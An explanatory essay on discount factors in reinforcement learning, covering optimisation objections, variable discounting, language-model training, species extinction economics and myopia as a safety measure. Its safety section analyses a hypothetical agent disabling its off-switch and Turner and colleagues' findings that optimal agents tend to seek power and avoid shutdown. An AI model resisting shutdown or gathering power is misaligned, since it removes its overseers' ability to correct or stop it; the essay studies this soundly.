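*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) raises a more fundamental objection about continuing tasks, which have no natural end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre. By the usual definition, the optimal policy in such a task has the highest discounted value from every state at once. Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus proved in 1959 that such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action separately in each state.

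Large problems have too many states for an agent to set its action in each one separately. The agent then uses function approximation, in which a single compact formula, such as a neural network, determines its actions in all states. It can follow only the policies that the formula can represent. These usually don't include the optimal policy, and one of them may be better than another from some states but worse from others.

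Suppose that a program chooses an advertisement for each visitor to a website, but can't tell new visitors from returning ones. It has to show everybody the same advertisement. One visitor in ten is returning, whatever the program does. Advertisement A earns 10 from a returning visitor and nothing from a new one, while B earns 4 and 3. With γ = 0.5, the discounted values are as follows:

| Policy | Value if the current visitor is returning | Value if the current visitor is new | Average reward |
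|---|---|---|---|
| Always show A | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Always show B | 7.1 | 6.1 | 3.1 |

A program that could recognise returning visitors would do best in both states by showing them A and everybody else B. If it can't recognise them, A is better in one state and B in the other, so the usual definition doesn't identify a best policy.

To rank the two, we have to decide how much each state counts. If we use only the state in which the program starts, and the first visitor is a returning one, A wins. The program would then show A forever and earn, on average, less than a third of what B would. Naik and colleagues reject this solution because it gives too much importance to the beginning of an endless task, and the agent may never see its starting state again.

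If we instead weight the states by how often the program visits them, A scores 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 and B scores 0.1 × 7.1 + 0.9 × 6.1 = 6.2. Each score is twice the average reward. When we draw the current state from the long-run distribution of visits, the expected reward at every later step equals the average g, so the discounted sum is g(1 + γ + γ² + …) = g/(1 − γ). Changing γ multiplies all the scores by the same number and doesn't change their ranking, so with these weights, maximising discounted value is the same as maximising average reward.

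Common algorithms such as Q-learning don't do this averaging, so γ still affects what they learn. In an example from Naik and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a delayed reward of 2. If each choice takes five steps and the 2 arrives on the last step, the second option earns twice as much per step. Q-learning will choose it only if 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, which requires a γ above about 0.84.

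Maximising discounted reward with γ above a critical value gives a Blackwell-optimal policy, which also maximises average reward. But the critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually doesn't know, and most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1. Naik and colleagues would still allow γ as an adjustable setting in an algorithm designed to maximise average reward.

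Their title is arguably too strong. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a family of methods that maximise the expected discounted value from the starting states. This objective gives every policy a single number, so it defines a proper optimisation problem even when function approximation limits the choice of policies. The dispute is therefore about whether the starting states should matter this much, and the answer depends on why γ is used. For the owner of the car park, the right quantity is the present value of all takings on the opening day, and early takings count for more because they can earn interest for longer. If a designer introduced γ only to speed up learning, it is hard to see why the first state should matter more than the millionth.

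### A factor that varies with the situation

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silviu Pitis derives the form of discounting from seven axioms about rational choice between prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from then on.

The first four are standard conditions under which an agent maximises expected utility. The fifth is that a policy's instructions for situations that can't arise make no difference. The sixth, dynamic consistency, is that the agent ranks policies for the next step onwards the same way just before and just after it acts. The seventh, horizon continuity, is that as n grows, following one policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as never switching.

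From these axioms Pitis derives the following formula, in which the agent takes action a in state s and then follows some policy:

utility now = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected utility from the next state

This looks like ordinary discounting, except that the factor Γ can differ between states and actions. It can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as there is discounting in the long run. The axioms allow a constant γ but don't require it.

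Pitis uses an example to show that a constant γ can be too restrictive. An agent walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff, and it can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Its designer assigns utilities of 100 to the low path, 0 to the middle one and 50 to the high one, and also assigns utilities to routes that include jumps. A constant γ ties the value of staying on a path forever to the value of staying one more step before jumping down, and these utilities don't fit that pattern. Choosing rewards to match the optimal policy at γ = 0.9 gives the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. No other constant γ below 1 removes the problem.

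With a constant γ, the controller chose the wrong speed for the machine that was more likely to break down at high speed. It chooses the right speed with a variable factor Γ that is 0.99 at normal speed and 0.98 at high speed. Γ could also follow the interest rate if the state includes the current rate.

Designers can keep a constant γ and still get the right behaviour from an agent that finds the best policy. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives every action the correct value, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. But constructing that reward function requires already knowing those values. The guarantee also doesn't apply to an agent that fails to find the best policy, because the constructed rewards may rank inferior policies wrongly, as in the cliff example.

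These axioms don't settle the dispute with Naik and colleagues, because horizon continuity already assumes that the distant future eventually stops mattering. Suppose an agent follows a policy that earns 1 per step for a million steps and then switches forever to one that earns nothing. Its average reward is 0, and remains 0 even if the switch is postponed to step one billion. Average reward therefore violates horizon continuity, and someone who cares equally about all steps can reject that axiom for the same reason they reject discounting.

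### How researchers train language models now

Researchers mostly train language models with γ = 1, and often with a single reward for the finished answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* explains that every answer has a limited length, so the total reward is finite without discounting. A smaller γ would multiply that single reward by γ^(T − 1) for an answer of T tokens (words or parts of words). With γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 500 tokens would keep 61% of its reward, and one of 5,000 tokens would keep less than 1%.

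*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) considers starting with a γ below 1 and raising it gradually during training, which would allow an established method for limiting the size of model updates. The paper rejects the idea as impractical because discounting would suppress the signal at the end of the answer, which is usually the only useful one, and the size of the rewards would keep changing as γ rose. These worries are reasonable, but their seriousness depends on γ. At 0.9999, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer still keeps 90% of its value.

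The same issue arises at the level of turns for language-model agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to complete tasks across several applications, such as changing one alarm and switching off the others. After each turn, the method runs the tests that define success and rewards the model for any increase in the share passed. It uses γ = 1 because the number of turns is limited and the rewards are bounded, so their sum is finite without discounting.

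With γ = 1, a turn that only looks something up gets the same credit as the turn after it, but with γ = 0.95 it gets 5% less, and the reduction compounds with each earlier turn. If an attempt takes twenty turns and earns a reward only at the end, the first turn gets 38% of the credit that the last one gets, even if the model had to look up the alarms before it could change any. This favours short attempts over thorough ones. Ma and colleagues found that γ = 0.95 did shorten attempts but also led to failures on hard tasks, and that models of all three sizes they tested did better without discounting.

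Ma and colleagues also compared their method, ProCredit, with GiGPO, an existing method that they gave the same progress rewards but left at its default γ of 0.95. With the largest model, on the easier of two test sets, GiGPO completed 57% of the tasks, a standard method that rewards only final success completed 75%, and ProCredit completed 79%. Ma and colleagues attribute GiGPO's poor result to its discount factor. But GiGPO and ProCredit also differ in other ways, so the paper's experiments that change only γ are better evidence of its effect.

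Sometimes a preference for shorter answers is the purpose. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, discount the reward for a correct answer so that models reason more briefly, since every extra token costs computing time. They show that for γ close to 1, the objective is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

where p is the chance of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct ones. As γ approaches 1, accuracy comes first and length only breaks ties, which is Blackwell optimality again.

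For example, suppose that a model can reason in three ways:

| Way of reasoning | Chance of a correct answer | Length in tokens | Discounted reward at γ = 0.9999 | Discounted reward at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 90% | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Medium | 90% | 600 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Short | 80% | 200 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

At γ = 0.9999, the best choice is the medium one, which saves 400 tokens with no loss of accuracy. Lowering γ to 0.999 makes the short one best, even though it is wrong twice as often. The switch happens at about 0.9997. Ayoub and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists when a model has finitely many policies to choose from, but it depends on the problem and is closer to 1 when the alternatives are nearly as good.

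In their experiments on mathematics problems, discounted training produced substantially shorter answers than undiscounted training and matched its accuracy. They discounted only for reasoning tokens and did not discount the reward for correct formatting. They also let the discounted models make more attempts during training, so that all the models processed a similar number of tokens. The harm that Ma and colleagues found is consistent with this result, because a factor of 0.95 per turn may be too low for tasks that need many turns.

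Ayoub and colleagues interpret their discount as a small cost per token. This is an economic reason of a kind, but it concerns the price of computing rather than the time value of money. Discounting also represents that cost only roughly. A wrong answer earns zero whether it takes 100 tokens or 10,000, so discounting doesn't penalize long failures. Subtracting a small amount from the reward for every token would penalize them too.

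## What a discounting agent does over the long run

A discount factor γ determines how much later harm an agent will accept in exchange for a gain now, whether the designer took the factor from an interest rate or chose it to make learning easier. A very small change in γ can determine whether the result is an endless gain or an endless loss.

### Two policies

Suppose that an agent must choose once and for all between two policies. Policy A earns 1 per step for ever. Policy B earns 1.1 per step for 500 steps and then loses 10 per step for ever. The discounted sums are

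- A: 1/(1 − γ)
- B: [1.1 × (1 − γ⁵⁰⁰) − 10 × γ⁵⁰⁰]/(1 − γ) = (1.1 − 11.1γ⁵⁰⁰)/(1 − γ)

Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 at every step, while option B gives 1.1 for 500 steps and −10 at every step after that. At γ = 0.99, A is worth 100. B's first 500 steps are worth 109.3, and its endless later losses subtract only 6.6 because γ⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.0066, so B is worth 102.7. The agent chooses B, although B's long-run average reward is −10 per step and A's is 1.

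| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon in steps | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 11 | B |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 102.7 | B |
| 0.995 | 200 | 200 | 39 | A |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −5,630 | A |

The switch happens where 11.1γ⁵⁰⁰ equals 0.1, at a γ of about 0.9906. If the losses began after 1,000 steps instead of 500, an agent with γ = 0.99 would accept a loss of 2,300 per step forever in return for the extra 0.1 per step before then.

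After 32 steps of B, the losses are close enough that the agent would switch to A if it could. This doesn't make it inconsistent, because at the start it would already have wanted the option to switch later. The example only works because the choice is irreversible, as it would be if B destroyed something irreplaceable.

We can use an interest rate to choose γ only if the reward is money and we know what it can earn. Suppose the rewards are euros and their owner can invest at 1.01% per step, the rate that corresponds to γ = 0.99. The owner could choose B, spend €1 per step as under A, and save the other 10 cents. After 500 steps the savings would be about €1,510. Covering the losses and still spending €1 per step forever would take €1,100, so B is the better policy. At 0.1% per step, the savings would reach only €65, and the owner would need €11,000. This reasoning doesn't apply to rewards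 such as points or years of good health, which can't be saved and invested.

The other monetary reasons for discounting don't help either. The rewards in the example aren't fixed in a currency, so inflation is irrelevant. People who depend on B become poorer after step 500, which is a reason to give their later losses more weight. Even if we know the economic discount rate, we can't use it to choose between A and B without knowing how long a step is. A rate of 3% a year favours B if a step is a year and A if it is a month.

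### Growth against discounting

In the two-policy example, the rewards stay level until the losses begin, but many real rewards grow while the agent waits. Tannira and Bettencourt give a simple rule for this case. The agent should wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and collect it when the two rates become equal, because a short delay raises the present value by the growth rate and lowers it by the discount rate.

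If a painting gains 3% in value every year and its owner discounts at 2%, each year of waiting raises the present value of a sale by about 1%. A sale in a hundred years is worth 2.65 times as much as a sale today, and a sale in two hundred years is worth even more. There is no best date to sell, so an owner who follows the rule never sells and receives nothing. With a discount rate above 3%, the owner should sell today. In practice, growth usually slows, so there is a best date.

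A reward that grows by a fixed amount each year is the simplest case of slowing growth. Suppose that it starts at zero and gains one unit a year. In year t it is growing at a rate of 1/t, which is 10% in year 10 and 5% in year 20. The best time to collect it is therefore

t = 1/(discount rate)

or 20 years at 5% and 100 years at 1%. The more patient agent ends up with five times as much. With γ = 0.99 per step, the best wait is about 100 steps, the same as the effective horizon.

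Tannira and Bettencourt also apply the rule to information. Suppose an agent can take a safe payoff every step or try an unknown option, which has a 10% chance of paying 1 per step forever and otherwise pays nothing. The agent learns after one trial whether the option pays. It should try the option if the safe payoff is below 0.1/(1 − 0.9γ). This threshold is 0.1 for an agent that cares only about the current step, 0.53 at γ = 0.9 and 0.92 at γ = 0.99. Impatient agents therefore explore less and earn less over their lifetimes.

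The rule is reversed for losses, so an agent should postpone a loss for as long as it grows more slowly than the discount rate. Suppose cleaning up a polluted site costs €1 million today, the cost rises by 3% a year, and the owner discounts at 5%. A clean-up in a hundred years will cost €19.2 million but has a present value of only €146,000. The owner will make the same calculation every year, so the clean-up never happens. Tannira and Bettencourt call this a ruinous course that only seems rational, and compare it to runaway debt.

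Postponing the clean-up can be sensible if the owner actually deposits €146,000 at 5%, because the deposit will cover the bill in a hundred years. If the owner spends the money instead, it won't be available when the bill is due. If illness among the neighbours is what grows by 3% a year, a deposit will not prevent it.

An agent will stop postponing only if the loss starts to grow faster than the discount rate. If the loss's growth rate starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year, an agent with a 5% discount rate waits fifty years, by which time the loss is 3.5 times as large. With a 2% discount rate, it waits twenty years, and the loss grows by 22%.

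A discounting agent prefers to delay a penalty, but people often choose a larger penalty now over a smaller one later, to get it over with. Tannira and Bettencourt explain this by dread, which adds to the loss for as long as a person waits. If the discount rate is 5% a year and each year of dread is as bad as 7.5% of the loss itself, waiting makes things worse, so the person should take the loss at once. A program has no dread unless its designer adds a penalty for waiting.

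### Harvesting a species to extinction

An owner of animals faces the same trade-off between growth and discounting, because animals left alive breed and money from selling them earns interest. The mathematician Colin Clark applied this to whaling and fishing in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973), which showed that someone who owns a whole population may profit most by killing all of it and investing the proceeds. This differs from the familiar problem of overfishing, in which nobody owns the fish and each boat takes what it can before the others do.

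Suppose a company owns 100,000 whales, the most the ocean can feed. A population of x whales has 0.1x(1 − x/100,000) surviving offspring a year, so a small population grows by nearly 10% a year and a larger one grows more slowly. Each whale killed earns the company €10,000 in profit, however few are left. The company can kill some whales immediately, then kill only as many each year as the population gains, forever.

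| Discount rate | Whales the company should keep | Whales killed per year afterwards | Present value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40,000 | 2,400 | €1,800 million |
| 5% | 25,000 | 1,875 | €1,125 million |
| 8% | 10,000 | 900 | €1,013 million |
| 10% or more | 0 | 0 | €1,000 million |

A whaling company that maximizes discounted profit kills whales until one more whale left alive would add new whales at the discount rate. At a discount rate of 10%, no whale would reproduce that fast, so the company kills them all.

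Clark himself set a higher threshold in another article that year, quoted in Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*. He wrote that maximising present value leads to extinction whenever the discount rate is more than twice the population's maximum rate of reproduction. For blue whales, whose maximum rate is about 10%, the threshold is about 20%. The factor of two allows for hunting costs. Whales are cheaper to find when there are more of them, so a whale left alive lowers hunting costs as well as producing offspring. In a simple model this saving is worth at most as much as the offspring, provided that killing the last whales doesn't lose money.

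That proviso is Clark's second condition. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, explains that the price must stay above the cost of catching one more animal even as the population shrinks to nothing. If each crew's catch falls in proportion to the population, and is worth twenty times the crew's costs when the population is at its full size, hunting stops paying once 5% of the animals are left. Sinn shows that in this case the owner never wants to drive the species extinct, however slowly it breeds. But he notes that shoaling fish, such as the Peruvian anchovy, may stay easy to catch down to the last ones.

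Rising costs don't protect every species. Some populations die out if they fall below a minimum size, because deaths then outnumber births. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) proves that extinction can be the most profitable plan, even at a low discount rate, when a population is only slightly above that minimum and catching animals would still be profitable below it. The population would take so long to recover that the later profits are worth very little today. Cropper also shows that when each extra animal caught brings a smaller benefit than the one before, a large population can be safe even if the discount rate is above its growth rate.

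The pessimistic reading of Clark doesn't hold for every fishery. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) describes a study of two Pacific tuna populations and Australia's northern tiger prawn and orange roughy. The researchers concluded that rebuilding stocks would also raise profits, so fishers and conservationists could want the same thing.

The University of Houston radio talk *Economics of Environment* describes a hypothetical company that killed every blue whale in 1960 and now earns more in interest than it would from whaling. The example assumes the company could have sold all the whales without driving down the price.

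Even where all the conditions hold, Clark's result covers only the owner's money, and leaves out what living whales are worth to other people and to the whales themselves. In the table's example, a company with a discount rate of 12% gives up €1,200 a year by leaving a €10,000 whale in the sea, and gets back at most €1,000 a year in offspring. If other people would pay more than €200 a year for each living whale, society should keep some, though the company still has no reason to. If the company kills them all, the proceeds can't replace blue whales for the people who would have wanted them.

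### Whose rate should an agent use?

The company owns both the whales and the proceeds, but many agents act for someone else, the principal. Suppose a fund manager faces the choice between A and B and has a 1% chance per step of leaving the job. A manager who cares only about results while in the job will choose B, and the client will bear the later losses. The chance of leaving is a hazard to the manager's reward but not to the client's, so the manager shouldn't discount the client's money for it. Similarly, an owner shouldn't set a program's γ to 0.99 just because they expect to replace the program after about 100 steps.

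When an agent handles the principal's own money, the right rate is usually the return the principal can get. The principal's impatience also deserves some weight if the consequences fall only on the principal. A client who would rather travel at sixty than at eighty can reasonably ask an adviser to plan for that. But the owner of the polluted site can't settle what the neighbours' health is worth by telling a program to discount at 5%, because the neighbours are the ones who will fall ill.

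A pension fund uses a discount rate mainly to work out how much money it needs. To pay €1 million in forty years, it needs €453,000 today if it will earn 2% a year and €142,000 if it will earn 5%. If it sets aside €142,000 and then earns 2%, it will have about €314,000 when the payment is due. Choosing too high a rate leaves younger members without most of their pensions, and older members' impatience doesn't justify that. The chance that some members will die before they collect belongs in the fund's forecast of payments and shouldn't be counted again in its discount rate.

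A state also has to consider its future citizens. A minister with a one-in-four chance of leaving office each year has an effective horizon of four years, but the country's horizon is longer. A single project may also need more than one rate. For a new hospital, fixed payments to the builder need a nominal rate, while savings in patients' travel costs, measured in today's prices, need a real rate. Neither rate applies to the patients' recovery.

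### Short horizons as a safety measure

Discounting might also make artificial agents safer. An agent that hardly values distant rewards has little reason to make long-term plans, including plans to gather resources or avoid being switched off. Some researchers therefore favour myopic training, which rewards an agent only for near-term results.

Suppose an agent can either let its operators switch it off and receive an immediate reward of 1, or spend a step disabling the switch and then earn 0.05 per step forever. Disabling the switch is worth 0.05γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.45 at γ = 0.9 and 4.95 at γ = 0.99. The agent will allow the shutdown only if γ is below about 0.95. But no value of γ is safe in general. If the agent could earn 2 per step after disabling the switch, it would disable it at any γ above one third.

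Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study such incentives for many possible reward functions at once. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it in a state s by

(1 − γ)/γ × average of (best discounted value from s − reward of s itself)

where the average is over reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2 at every γ. A state that lets the agent choose between two places to stay for good has a power of 2/3.

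In other states, the agent's power depends on its horizon. In one such state, the agent can stay put or visit a neighbouring state, but it must come straight back after each visit. Its power is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0 and falls to 0.58 as γ approaches 1, because having to come back matters only to a far-sighted agent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that short-sighted agents may tend to gather short-term power, and far-sighted agents long-term power.

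Turner and colleagues' theorems also depend on γ. Suppose that everything an agent could do after going left has a counterpart after going right, and that going right also offers extra options. Then, for any γ, going right is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left, counting all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states. If the extra options are ever worth choosing, going right is optimal for strictly more of these reward functions at every γ between 0 and 1, so a short horizon alone doesn't remove the tendency. It can disappear at γ = 0, when the agent considers only the next reward.

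These conditions are hard to satisfy. Results for agents that maximise average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1, apply to more environments. Such agents tend to end up where they can choose among many long-run outcomes, so they tend to avoid shutdown. In the game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, though most look nothing like the game's score. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their proofs cover only perfectly optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Designers also don't choose reward functions at random, so what holds for most reward functions may not hold for the ones designers use.

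A low γ also doesn't guarantee short-term behaviour, because the reward itself can depend on what people expect to happen later. A program rewarded for today's rise in a company's share price has reason to act now to increase profits in ten years, since investors already pay for the profits they expect. The same is true if the reward comes from people who rate each action by the consequences they expect.

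An agent with a short horizon neglects delayed harm. An agent with γ = 0.99 chooses policy B because the losses are far away, and it would still choose B if the losses fell on other people. Myopia removes the incentive for harmful plans whose rewards come late, but not for actions that bring reward now and do damage later. A designer who foresees the damage can include it in the immediate reward as a penalty. A penalty of more than 0.1 per step would make even an agent with γ = 0 choose A, but the designer then has to do the long-range thinking for the agent.

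Researchers mostly set the discount factor γ to 1 when training language models, so the length of the training task, rather than discounting, limits the horizon. A reward at the end of a task gives the model no direct incentive to care about later events, but tasks that last for weeks would weaken this limit.

### How language models trade off money over time

The discount factor used in training is also separate from the preferences a language model expresses when asked to choose. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured these preferences with an experiment like those on human impatience, asking models to choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum were $2,000, for example, the model would be giving money at that delay half the weight of money now.

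The researchers then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to each model's weights. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the hyperbola fitted closely and the exponential poorly. Across models, hyperbolic fits improved with scale while exponential fits got worse. In the main analysis, the researchers left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve.

The hyperbolic shape of a model's discount curve doesn't show how patient the model is, so the researchers can't infer from it that larger models place considerable weight on the future. A hyperbola with k = 0.5 per month gives money five years away a weight of 3%, while an exponential with a rate of 1% a month gives it 55%. A hyperbola puts more weight on the very distant future than any exponential does, but the experiment tested delays only up to five years.

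Every question offered an immediate $1,000, so the experiment did not test whether the models would reverse their choices as two future payments came closer. As in similar experiments with people, the answers may partly reflect inflation or interest. A model also can't spend the $1,000, so its answers may simply imitate what people write about such choices.

Stated preferences are also an imperfect guide to what a model does. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, even the largest models named the option they had ranked highest only somewhat more than 60% of the time.
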